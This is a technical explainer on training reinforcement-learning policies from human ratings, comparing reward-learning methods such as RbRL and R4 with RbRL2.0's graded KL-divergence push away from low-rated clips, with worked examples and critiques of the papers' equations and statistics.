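# Using human ratings directly to shape a policy: staying further from low-rated behaviour than from high-rated behaviour

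## Ratings, policies and the idea in outline

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program improves by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a good reward by hand. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe reward design as an informal, error-prone process in which practitioners tinker with the reward until the agent behaves acceptably, and sometimes end up rewarding something they never wanted.

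A person can instead watch the agent and rate what it did, say from "very bad" to "very good". Engineers usually fit a reward function to those ratings and then train the agent on it. In *RbRL2.0*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) propose also using the rated behaviour itself in training, to push the agent strongly away from badly rated behaviour and only gently away from behaviour with better ratings.

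### From a clip to a changed policy

Walker, a two-legged figure in a physics simulator, is a common test for learning algorithms. At each time step the simulator supplies a state, which for Walker is 24 numbers describing joint angles, velocities and the orientation of the torso. The agent responds with an action, six numbers that set the forces on its limbs. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in a given state. It is usually a neural network that gives a probability to every possible action in each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory, a record of states and actions in order. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

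An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so the figure falls over. The system shows a person short clips of these attempts. The person puts each clip in one of n rating classes, numbered from 0 for the worst to n-1 for the best. With four classes, the labels might be "very bad", "bad", "good" and "very good".

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran this procedure with people, who spent half an hour rating one- to two-second clips of the simulated bodies Cheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. For Walker, a program replaced the human rater and sorted segments into classes by applying evenly spaced cut-offs to the simulator's own scores. It labelled 1,000 segments of 50 steps each, while the agent trained for 4 million steps, so at most about one step in eighty fell inside a rated segment.

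The reward model covers the other seventy-nine. It is a second network that takes a state and an action and predicts how good that step is. The sum of its predictions over a segment, usually with later steps counting slightly less, is the segment's predicted return. Training adjusts the model until the predicted returns agree with the ratings people gave. White and colleagues call the whole scheme rating-based reinforcement learning, or RbRL.

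The agent then acts again, the reward model scores each step, and training changes the policy to reduce a quantity called the policy loss. In RbRL, the rated clips affect the policy only through the reward model. Wu and colleagues include the clips directly in the policy loss. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) use the term "policy shaping" for methods that bring human input directly into the policy, and "reward shaping" for methods that bring it into the reward.

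### Ratings and preferences

Most systems that learn from human judgement use comparisons rather than ratings. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues applied this approach to deep reinforcement learning by asking people to choose the better of two short clips. Chatbot developers later adopted it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) reports that language-model developers commonly train on rankings and often keep ratings only as extra information.

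A comparison shows which of two clips a person prefers, but not whether either is any good. White and colleagues give an example of what the person cannot tell the system: "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" If one clip shows Walker toppling forwards after half a step and the other shows it toppling backwards at once, the first may win the comparison even though both are very bad. Lambert makes the same observation about text, where the "chosen" answer may be the less incorrect of two wrong ones. Letting people declare a tie does not help much, because a tie between two good clips looks the same as a tie between two bad ones.

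This matters for a rule about how far a policy should stay from each piece of behaviour, because the rule needs a level for every clip and a preference gives only an order within a pair. Ratings convert easily into preferences, since if two clips fall in different classes, the one in the higher class is preferred. Lambert describes text datasets whose makers did this by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Preferences cannot be converted into ratings, because even a complete ranking built from thousands of comparisons does not show where good behaviour begins.

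Ratings also lose information, because the learning algorithm cannot distinguish between two clips in the same class. White and colleagues concede that ratings may therefore yield a less refined reward than comparisons do. A four-class rating carries up to two bits of information and a strict comparison carries one, but a rating of only "good" or "bad" carries no more than the comparison.

It isn't clear whether people find it easier to rate behaviour or to compare it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find relative judgements easier. But the 20 participants in White and colleagues' study found comparisons more demanding than ratings, and gave about 14 ratings a minute against 8.7 preferences. However, they were using only two rating classes. Each preference also covered two clips, so participants got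 through more clips a minute when comparing (over 17) than when rating (about 14).

### How training moves a policy

The standard tool for changing a policy is the policy gradient. The policy acts, the reward shows how well things went, and training then raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to how far its outcome beat some baseline. Where the outcome fell short of the baseline, training lowers it. Lambert gives the update in a form that goes back to an early algorithm called REINFORCE, which for a single action comes to

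$$\Delta\theta \propto (G-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s, G for the return that followed the action, and b for the baseline. The gradient term is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the log of π(a | s) fastest. With a baseline of 3, an action that led to a return of 5 gets a push of +2 and becomes more probable, while an action that led to a return of 1 gets a push of -2 and becomes less probable. A term that raises the probability of some behaviour works as attraction, and a term that lowers it works as repulsion. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore already contains repulsion, because it makes an action less probable when the return falls below the baseline.

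With the baseline set to 0 in the example, the better action still gains probability on average. Both actions get a positive push, but the better one gets a larger push, and because probabilities must sum to one, it gains at the other's expense. Lambert shows that a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the expected update unchanged, and it is used to reduce noise.

That result depends on the data being on-policy, meaning that the current policy produced the actions. Rated clips are mostly stored data, and training has usually changed the policy by the time a person has watched and labelled them. The stored actions then occur in the old policy's proportions, so the effects of the baseline no longer cancel and the choice of zero point affects what the policy learns.

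The textbook correction weights each stored sample by the probability that the current policy gives it, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) warns that these weights can become unstable as the two policies diverge, and that over a whole sequence they can grow or shrink exponentially with length. For example, if the current policy makes every step of a 50-step segment 10% more probable than the old one did, the segment's weight is 1.1 to the power 50, or about 117, while 10% less probable at every step gives a weight of about 0.005. Popular algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) therefore clip the ratio to a band around 1, which limits how much the policy gains from moving further in a single round.

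Training through a reward model largely avoids this difficulty in the policy update, because the old ratings train the reward model, which then scores new behaviour. The difficulty remains for a method that puts the rated clips themselves into the policy loss.

### Measuring how far one behaviour is from another

"Further from" needs a measure. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains as the information lost when a distribution Q stands in for a distribution P:

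$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and has no upper limit. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In one of Santana's exercises, a robot's path contains an obstacle with probability 0.7, but a model puts the probability at 0.5. The divergence from truth to model is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. Swapping the two gives about 0.087, so the difference here is small.

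The result is different in more lopsided cases. Suppose that in a certain posture, Walker swings its leg half the time and locks its knee half the time in the low-rated clips, while the current policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

| Direction | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clips first, policy second | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) | 1.61 |
| Policy first, clips second | 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) | 0.64 |

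If the policy stops locking the knee altogether, the first figure becomes infinite and the second rises to 0.69. The figures differ because the formula averages over the behaviour in the first distribution. Behaviour that the clips contain and the policy lacks counts very heavily when the clips come first, but drops out of the sum when the policy comes first. A policy can therefore be extremely far from the bad clips in one order and moderately close in the other, so anyone who says that a policy "stays away" from something has to specify the order.

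KL divergence is more familiar in this field as a way to keep a policy from drifting too far. When developers train language models on human feedback, they often penalise divergence from a reference policy, typically a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Repulsion from bad clips instead aims to increase the divergence between the policy and the behaviour in those clips.

### The rule and its two readings

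Wu and colleagues start from the intuition that "a good policy should deviate more from samples with lower ratings" and less from samples with higher ones. In tennis, for example, missing the ball and hitting it out both lose the point, but missing is the worse failure, and a player who treats the two alike ignores that difference. For Walker with four classes, a good policy under this rule should be furthest from the clips in which the figure collapses at once, closer to those of staggering, closer still to those of a passable but clumsy walk, and closest to the very good ones. Wu and colleagues derive a training method from the rule, RbRL2.0, whose loss is meant to push the policy away from every class except the top one, and hardest from the bottom one.

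The idea combines two claims. The first is that a good policy diverges less from a rating class the higher that class is rated. A researcher can check this by taking any policy that performs well, however it was produced, and measuring its divergence from each class. The second claim, which Wu and colleagues infer from the first with a "hence", is that adding a graded push to the policy loss will make the agent learn faster or end up better. Checking this takes two training runs that differ only in the push, repeated often enough to rule out luck.

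Either claim could hold without the other. The reward alone might well lead good policies to lie furthest from the worst clips, in which case an extra push would add nothing. Or the push might help by moving the policy away from poor behaviour early on, even if the finished policy showed no such ordering. The weight on a push is also different from the distance that results. A loss can push hardest against the worst class and still leave the policy closer to it than to some other class, depending on where the policy began and which behaviour the reward favoured.

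### Five views of how ratings should reach the policy

White and colleagues, and later Kharyal and colleagues, use ratings only to fit a reward model and train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues keep the reward model and add the graded push away from every rating class except the best. An older line of work, which Najar and Chetouani survey, treats a person's feedback as advice about the action the agent has just taken and applies it directly to the policy. Other researchers train the policy to imitate highly rated behaviour and leave everything else out of the policy loss. The remaining methods let the policy learn from both good and bad behaviour but limit how far the bad examples can push it.

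## The case for using ratings only to learn a reward

A reward model extends a person's ratings to behaviour that nobody rated, and it also estimates how much each step in a clip contributed to the clip's rating. One rating of a Walker clip covers all 50 steps and can't show which steps earned it, but many ratings together can. Suppose a rater puts a clip of 50 sound steps in the top class and a clip of 40 sound steps and 10 stumbles in a lower one. To fit both ratings, the model has to predict less reward for a stumble than for a sound step.

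Because the learned reward gives a value to each step, the policy can do better than any clip the rater saw. If the best rated clip contains 45 sound steps and 5 stumbles, a policy that imitates it will keep stumbling, whereas maximising predicted reward favours removing the stumbles. Wu, White and colleagues (2025) come close to testing this in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*. They collected all their simulated ratings early in training, when a nearly random policy produced mostly poor segments. With a suitable number of rating classes, their final policies still outscored policies trained on the simulator's own reward. They did not compare those policies with the best rated segment, but the policies must have gone well beyond most of what the ratings covered.

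The same freedom lets a policy find behaviour that the reward model overrates. Kharyal and colleagues describe a possible safeguard, a penalty on high predicted rewards for steps outside the rated data, but they did not use it in their experiments.

### Why not train the policy on the judgements directly?

A reward model is fitted to human judgements, so it can't contain more information about what people want than the judgements do, and it will usually contain less. Yet for language models trained on comparisons, fitting a reward and then running reinforcement learning usually does better in practice than training on the comparisons directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that the two methods give the same policy under idealised conditions, mainly that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of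 functions.

The best-supported explanation of those tested is that good behaviour is often easier to recognise than to produce. A limited set of judgements may be enough to learn a simple test of quality, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well on some simple test. For Walker, the analogous claim would be that "upright and moving forward" is easier to learn than the forces on six joints that achieve it.

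*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) partly supports using ratings only to learn a reward. It compares ordinary reward models with rewards computed from a language model's own probabilities. The ordinary models performed better when answers were reworded or translated, because the probability-based rewards depended more on exact wording. The probability-based rewards did as well or better on two unfamiliar subjects, mathematics and code.

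Razin and colleagues also cast doubt on one version of the recognising-and-producing argument, which holds that probability-based rewards do badly because the model has to learn to produce good answers as well as judge them. They trained a model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It judged new examples with 99.3% accuracy but produced no correct routes. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds that whether learning a reward first works better than training the policy directly on ratings depends on how the assumed models of reward and policy are wrong.

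All of this work compares training with a reward model to training without one. A policy can be trained with a reward model and also be kept further from low-rated behaviour than from high-rated behaviour, so a good argument for learning a reward is not by itself an argument against also using the ratings directly.

### How RbRL turns ratings into a reward

White and colleagues first predict the return of each rated segment σ by summing the reward model's predictions for its steps. They then rescale these returns so that the lowest in the rated data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. R̃ denotes the rescaled return.

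White and colleagues then set the boundaries between classes so that each class holds as many segments as the rater put in it. Suppose someone rates ten segments and calls four "very bad", three "bad", two "good" and one "very good". The model's rescaled returns for these segments, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.41, 0.50, 0.62, 0.78 and 1. The first boundary falls halfway between the fourth and fifth values, at 0.25. The others are set the same way, at 0.56 and 0.89. This method guarantees that the counts match, but the model may still put the wrong segments in each class, which training has to correct.

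For class i, with lower boundary B<sub>i</sub> and upper boundary B<sub>i+1</sub>, the model's probability that the rater would choose the class is

$$Q_\sigma(i)=\frac{e^{-\kappa(\tilde R-B_i)(\tilde R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-\kappa(\tilde R-B_j)(\tilde R-B_{j+1})}}$$

The constant κ sets how sharply the model separates the classes. The product in a class's exponent is negative only when the return lies between that class's two boundaries, so the class containing the return gets the highest probability. This example uses the segment with a return of 0.41 and sets κ to 30, the value White and colleagues use to illustrate the formula.

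| Class | Range | Product | Exponential | Probability | Loss if the rater chose this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "very bad" | 0 to 0.25 | 0.0656 | 0.140 | 6.1% | 2.81 |
| 1, "bad" | 0.25 to 0.56 | -0.0240 | 2.054 | 88.9% | 0.12 |
| 2, "good" | 0.56 to 0.89 | 0.0720 | 0.115 | 5.0% | 3.00 |
| 3, "very good" | 0.89 to 1 | 0.2832 | 0.0002 | 0.01% | 9.33 |

The last column is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Training adjusts the reward network to reduce the total loss over all rated segments. With the boundaries held fixed, the effect on one segment has a simple form:

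$$\frac{\partial \log Q_\sigma(i)}{\partial \tilde R}=2\kappa\Big(m_i-\sum_j Q_\sigma(j)\,m_j\Big)$$

Here m<sub>i</sub> is the midpoint of class i. Training raises the predicted return when the rater's class is above the model's average predicted class and lowers it when the rater's class is below. For the example segment, the slope is almost zero if the rater chose "bad", about 19 for "good" and about 32 for "very good".

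An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the unscaled step rewards. The algorithm can be PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience.

### What happened when people gave the ratings

The 20 participants in White and colleagues' study were new to these simulators. Seven worked on Cheetah, seven on Swimmer and six on Hopper. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving preferences, in random order with a break between. On average, they gave more ratings than preferences.

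The two methods produced similar average scores on Cheetah, and ratings did better on Swimmer. The Cheetah average includes one rating run that ended below -10, while most runs ended above 20. White and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have understood the task. They also compare the three best participants for each method, and there ratings did clearly better, but this comparison is weak because it selects people by their results. Hopper's task was a backflip, which the simulator doesn't score. Hopper learned it with both methods, and White and colleagues judged from videos that the rating-trained flip looked better.

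The study had six or seven people per task and shows that ratings from novices can train a usable reward. It doesn't establish that ratings work better than preferences. Because it used only two rating classes, it also can't show how much a finer rating scale would help.

A separate test varied the number of rating classes from two to eight. The only rater was one of the paper's authors, who did three runs at each setting on Cheetah. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. In simulation, more classes helped on Walker but hurt on Quadruped, perhaps because the evenly spaced cut-offs suited one task better than the other.

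RbRL also needs tuning. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) varied κ between 0.1 and 10 with simulated ratings. The average score stayed between 839 and 923 on Walker with two classes, but ranged from 228 to 478 on Quadruped with six classes, with large variation between runs. They recommend a κ near 1. At that setting, the example segment above would have class probabilities of 26%, 28%, 26% and 21%, so the model would hardly distinguish the classes.

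### Using only the order of the ratings

In January 2026, Kharyal and colleagues published R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), a successor to RbRL that needs no class boundaries. R4 draws one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and computes the mean squared error between the ranks and the ratings. Suppose clips from classes 0, 1, 2 and 3 have predicted returns of 12, 9, 20 and 31. Their ranks are 1, 0, 2 and 3, so the error is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.5. If training raises the second return from 9 to 15, the error falls to zero. Ordinary ranks change in jumps and provide no useful gradient for training, so R4 uses a smooth approximation to them.

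Kharyal and colleagues object that RbRL's loss draws every clip in a class towards the middle of that class's range, although the clips may differ in quality. The derivative above shows that, with κ at 30, clips in the middle classes do settle near the middle. In the top class, however, the midpoint is always above the model's average guess, so training keeps raising the return. The reverse happens in the bottom class. The broader objection still holds, because the loss favours some values within a class over others without any basis in the ratings.

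R4's loss provably reaches its minimum for exactly those reward functions that put every clip above every clip from a lower class. The proof assumes that raters make no mistakes and that the network can express the rater's true reward. The proof also tolerates some error in the smooth ranks, up to about 0.41 of a rank with four classes. But the result does not identify the true reward, because many reward functions can order the rated clips correctly and still disagree about behaviour nobody rated. A loss that counted wrongly ordered pairs would have the same set of solutions.

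R4 therefore keeps the order of the ratings and discards their level. This loses little here, because adding a constant to every step's reward does not change which policy is best when all episodes have the same length. The level can't be discarded so easily in a method that uses ratings to select which clips to push the policy away from.

The experiments favour R4 over RbRL. Kharyal and colleagues ran both on six simulated tasks, with simulated ratings and five runs each.

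| Task | R4, final score | RbRL, final score |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 |

The p-values for these final scores look too small for five runs. In the comparison with one rival method, the averages are 737 and 627, with standard deviations of 173 and 199. The reported p-value is 0.005, but five runs per method would give nearly 0.4. The area under the learning curve is a safer measure, and by that measure R4 beat RbRL on three of the six tasks (Walker walking, Cheetah and Humanoid) at the paper's corrected threshold. R4 also had its own schedule for requesting ratings and its own way of choosing clips, although the rival methods did no better when they used the same schedule.

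Eight people then rated fixed sets of clips. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a simulated arm, and six rated clips of Hopper. Each person chose how many rating classes to use, between 4 and 12. With 100 ratings per person, R4 averaged -27.7 on Reacher against RbRL's -44.6, and 1,410 on Hopper against 724. Both differences were significant, even though the participants used the scale very differently and left some classes nearly empty. This is better evidence for ratings with several levels than White and colleagues' study, though it compares two ways of learning from ratings and includes no preferences.

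### Treating ratings as numbers, or as one signal among several

In their multi-task paper, Wu and colleagues keep RbRL's classification and add a regression. They convert each rating into a target return and train the reward model to match it:

$$R_i(\sigma)=\log\Big(1+\alpha\sum_t y_i\Big)$$

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the clip's rating and α is 0.5. For a clip of 50 steps, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become targets of about 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. The gap between the worst class and the next is therefore much wider than the gap between "good" and "very good". The training loss combines regression and classification, with weights that the model learns.

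RbRL seems to account for how close one rating is to another, although Wu and colleagues argue that it doesn't. In the worked example, a segment that the model places in "bad" incurs a loss of 3.00 if the rater chose "good" and 9.33 if the rater chose "very good", because RbRL arranges the classes along a single scale of returns. The regression may still help for other reasons. Across six simulated tasks, with two to six classes and ten runs per setting, the combined method consistently beat RbRL, though none of the ratings came from people. Fixed equal weights sometimes did about as well as learned ones. The claim that the combined method beats training on the true reward is less secure, since it depends on the number of classes, which Wu and colleagues compared after the runs.

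A reward model can also combine ratings with other evidence. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) fits one reward to ratings, preferences, demonstrations and emergency stops. It models ratings with an ordered logit, a standard statistical model in which the rating depends on where a noisy judgement of quality falls among cut-points that need not be evenly spaced. Each kind of feedback has its own probability formula, so nobody has to convert a stop into a rating or tune weights between the different kinds. The combined rewards outperformed rewards learned from a single kind of feedback, and the resulting policies coped better with changes to the environment.

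### Scoring whole episodes

Some tasks are hard to judge from a short clip. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, have the rater give one score, from 0 to K-1, at the end of each episode. Their model describes the whole episode τ by a list of features φ(τ), such as whether the agent reached its goal, and learns a set of weights w<sub>i</sub> for each score:

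$$P(y=i\mid\tau)=\frac{e^{w_i\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}e^{w_j\cdot\phi(\tau)}}$$

The reward for an episode is its expected score. This can capture goals that depend on the agent's history, such as collecting three coins before reaching the exit, but it does not divide credit among individual steps.

The algorithm adds a bonus to each estimated reward to allow for uncertainty, then picks the policy with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as scores accumulate, so the agent tries promising behaviour early and relies on its estimates later. Elahi and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy over N episodes. They prove that regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of N. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound is only about ten times as large, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

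The proof assumes that the agent already knows how its actions change the environment. It also requires a certain matrix to be invertible, which can't be true of the model as written, because adding the same vector to every w<sub>i</sub> leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Setting one set of weights to zero would remove that redundancy. The bound's constants grow exponentially with the permitted size of the weights. In the experiments, Elahi and colleagues replaced the theoretical bonus with a simpler one. They report that the agent learned an optimal policy in small grid worlds with simulated scores. The theorem doesn't cover neural-network policies for bodies like Walker.

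### What happens to the clips afterwards

All of these methods fit a reward to the rated clips and then train the policy on that reward. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the RbRL2.0 paper, argues that this leaves the clips' value for policy learning unexplored. A "very bad" clip of Walker records 50 states and actions that led to a fall. Under RbRL with PPO, once the reward is fitted, the policy learns to avoid that fall only by trying something similar and receiving a low predicted reward.

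The complaint is weaker for SAC. Kharyal and colleagues store the agent's past steps and recalculate their rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can keep learning from old failures. But the policy is still trained on the model's score for each step, never on the person's rating. If the model scores a bad clip too highly, the policy learns from the wrong score, even though a person has already labelled the clip "very bad".

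## The case for pushing the policy away from every class but the best

If the ratings of clips shaped the policy directly, they would still influence it where the reward model is wrong. Training would also make direct use of failures, its most plentiful data, because an untrained agent fails at nearly everything it tries. Yongcan Cao of the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA), a co-author of RbRL2.0, calls failure data "cheap and abundant" in UTSA's *Can robots “fail forward”?*. Expert demonstrations are expensive and sometimes impossible to collect. His example is a drone that flies a route and doesn't find its target. The same route shifted a few feet to one side would probably fail too, so he wants the drone to try something quite different, such as another altitude or a wider camera view.

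The example works because nearby routes fail for the same reason. A known failure rules out only the behaviour close to it, and most other behaviour may fail too, so an agent that only avoided its past failures could keep finding new ones for a long time. Cao thinks failures alone can be enough when they are systematic, but says that combining them with demonstrations gives better results.

### Methods that treat all failures alike

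Cao's group began with tasks in which the agent gets a reward only when it succeeds, so early training offers almost nothing to learn from. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Failure Under Sparse Reward Environments*, Wu, Siddique and colleagues (2024) trained the policy to make its actions as different as possible from those in failed runs. They combined this with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed run as a success at reaching wherever it ended up.

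Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a second network, called a discriminator, to measure the dissimilarity. They ran a random policy and had people with a basic understanding of each task evaluate the runs, which gave them a set of failures. The discriminator D takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1. It should return a high number for the agent's current behaviour and a low one for steps from the failures. The objective is

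$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_d]-\lambda_1\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}[\log(1-D)]\Big)-\lambda_2 H(\pi_\theta)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy, π<sub>f</sub> stands for the failed runs, H is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its actions are, and the λs are weights. Minimising L trains the policy to collect reward, behave unlike the failed runs and keep its actions varied.

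The reward r<sub>d</sub> is the "densified" reward of the title. It adds λ<sub>1</sub> log D to the task's own reward, so the agent gets a signal at every step even if it has never succeeded. A further bonus between 0 and λ<sub>3</sub> is larger for actions that turn out better than the policy's average in the same state.

An ideal discriminator D would output the fraction of a step's occurrences that come from the agent, with the agent's behaviour and the failures weighted equally. If a step is nine times as common in the failures as in the agent's behaviour, D is 0.1 and log D is -2.30. If the step is equally common in both, log D is -0.69, and if it is nine times as common in the agent's behaviour, log D is -0.11. The penalty therefore shrinks as the agent's behaviour becomes less like its old failures.

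Wu and Cao base the design on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another is trained to tell them from real examples. In their version both networks are trained toward the same goal, because the policy is trained to be easy to tell apart from the failures. However, the printed objective has the discriminator maximise L, and because of the minus sign before the bracket, that would train it to confuse the agent with the failures. The gradient in their pseudocode is correct if the program takes a descent step. The pseudocode also subtracts entropy in a step meant to increase the objective, which would make the policy less varied.

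Both methods sort behaviour into failure and everything else, so a Walker that collapses at once would count the same as one that staggers for ten metres before falling. Wu and colleagues argue in the RbRL2.0 paper that treating all failures equally could make exploration unstable, and that ratings offer a way to grade failures.

### The graded loss, step by step

RbRL2.0 appeared in January 2025. Wu and colleagues revised and retitled the paper that November, after a NeurIPS workshop had accepted it. They renamed the method RbRL-KL but kept the same loss.

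The method stores rated clips in one buffer per class. With four classes, buffer 0 holds the "very bad" clips and buffer 3 the "very good" ones. The method then fits a multivariate Gaussian to each buffer except the top one, and another to the trajectories that the current policy has just produced. A multivariate Gaussian is a bell curve in several dimensions, defined by the mean of each feature and a covariance matrix that records how much the features vary and how they vary together.

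Each Walker step has 24 state numbers and 6 action numbers, so a Gaussian over single steps has 30 means and 465 distinct covariance entries. Wu and colleagues don't specify whether the Gaussian covers single steps or whole clips, but single steps seem much more likely, because a 50-step clip has 1,500 features and the KL formula would then need more than 1,500 clips in each class. White and colleagues labelled only 1,000 Walker clips in total.

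For every class but the best, the method computes the KL divergence from the class's Gaussian, D<sub>i</sub>, to the policy's, and adds it to the ordinary policy gradient with a weight ω<sub>i</sub>. Wu and colleagues print the update as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,\hat R\big]-\nabla_\theta\sum_{i=0}^{n-2}\omega_i\,D_{KL}(D_i\,\|\,D_{\pi_\theta})$$

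The first term raises the probability of actions in proportion to the return R̂ that the reward model predicts. Wu and colleagues intend the second term to push the policy further from low-rated behaviour than from high-rated behaviour, though the signs need checking.

The weights are 1.0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06 from the worst class upwards, roughly halving at each step. A run with four classes uses the first three. Because the weights are assigned from the bottom, the second-best class has a weight of 0.5 on a three-class scale but 0.06 on a six-class scale. A finer scale therefore makes the push away from second-best behaviour much weaker. The RbRL2.0 experiments used the same weights for all three simulated bodies, and Wu and colleagues leave the choice of values as an open question.

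The ratings don't determine the strength of the push relative to the reward. RbRL fits its reward model to rescaled returns, so doubling every predicted reward leaves the fit to the ratings unchanged. But in the printed update, this doubles the reward term without changing the push term, which halves the push's relative strength. PPO implementations often standardise the reward term, which would solve the problem, but the printed update doesn't include this step.

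The pseudocode has two stages. In the first, people rate trajectories from the initial policy, and the reward model learns from the ratings. In the second, the policy trains on the reward and the stored clips, without new ratings. Taken literally, this means every class contains the movements of an untrained policy, and the "very good" class contains the luckiest of them. The policy would then be pushed away from behaviour that it would soon stop producing anyway if training succeeded. However, the pseudocode may leave out later rounds of rating.

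### Why "good" counts as a failure

Wu and colleagues class every clip below the top rating as a failure, including those that a person labelled "good". They reason that "good" clips are still undesired, though less so than lower-rated ones. A policy that has reached "good" should keep improving, and a weak push away from that behaviour gives it an incentive to do so.

Whether a clip counts as a failure then depends on the rating scale as well as the clip. If the only labels are "bad" and "good", a good clip is in the top class and does not push the policy away. If the scale also includes "very good", the same clip does push the policy away, even though the rater's opinion of it hasn't changed.

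The scale can also change during training. In R4, Kharyal and colleagues start by distinguishing finely between poor clips, merge these into a single low class as the agent improves, and add a new class when a clip falls outside the existing range. R4 can do this safely because it uses only the order of the ratings. With a graded push, each change would alter the weights on stored clips, and a new top class would push the policy away from the clips that were previously the best. That might be reasonable, since an improving agent should move beyond its earlier best behaviour, but the push would then depend on when the rater decided to extend the scale.

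Wu and colleagues write that the policy should mimic clips in the top class, "very good", but no term in the loss raises the probability of the behaviour in those clips. Only the learned reward can move the policy towards it.

### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose a single feature describes the agent's behaviour, and every Gaussian has a variance of 1. The policy's mean is 0. The "very bad" clips have a mean of -2, the "bad" clips -1 and the "good" clips 1. The KL divergence between two of these Gaussians is half the squared distance between their means. If training raises the weighted sum of the divergences between the policy and each class, each class pushes the policy's mean away from its own with a force equal to the class's weight times the distance between the two means.

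| Class | Mean | Weight | KL divergence | Push on the policy's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very bad" | -2 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
| "Bad" | -1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| "Good" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | -0.25 |
| Total | | | | +2.25 |

The good class pushes the policy away a little, but the net push is still away from the worst class and towards the good one, as intended.

The worst class dominates largely because it is twice as far from the policy as either of the others, and a KL push grows with distance, without limit. Even if all three weights were 1, the pushes would be 2, 1 and -1, and their total of 2 would still point the same way.

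### Do the printed equations push or pull?

Wu and colleagues usually describe the new term as a penalty on similarity to the failures, but in one sentence they write that it "penalizes the deviation" from them, which is the opposite. The equations don't easily settle which they meant, because they are the same in both versions of the paper and contain two sign problems that partly cancel.

The final line of the pseudocode adds the gradient of J to the policy's parameters, so training increases J. J subtracts the KL terms, so increasing it reduces them, and reducing a KL divergence brings two distributions closer together. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) relies on this property to keep a robot's policy close to a person's, and shows that, for Gaussian policies, limiting the KL divergence in each state also limits the distance between the two policies'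 average actions. With the standard KL formula, the printed update would change the total in the worked example from 2.25 to -2.25 and pull the policy towards the worst class.

The KL formula in the paper isn't the standard one, however. For Gaussians P and Q with k features, means μ and covariance matrices Σ, the standard formula is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\Big((\mu_p-\mu_q)^{T}\Sigma_q^{-1}(\mu_p-\mu_q)+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_q}{\det\Sigma_p}+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_p\Sigma_q^{-1})-k\Big)$$

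Wu and colleagues print the second bracket of the term that compares the means as (μ<sub>q</sub> - μ<sub>p</sub>), which makes the whole term negative. For the "very bad" class in the example, their formula gives a divergence of -2 instead of 2. A KL divergence can't be negative, so this is almost certainly a typing error. But the KL terms already have a minus sign in front of them, so the error turns the pull on the means back into a push, and the total is +2.25 again.

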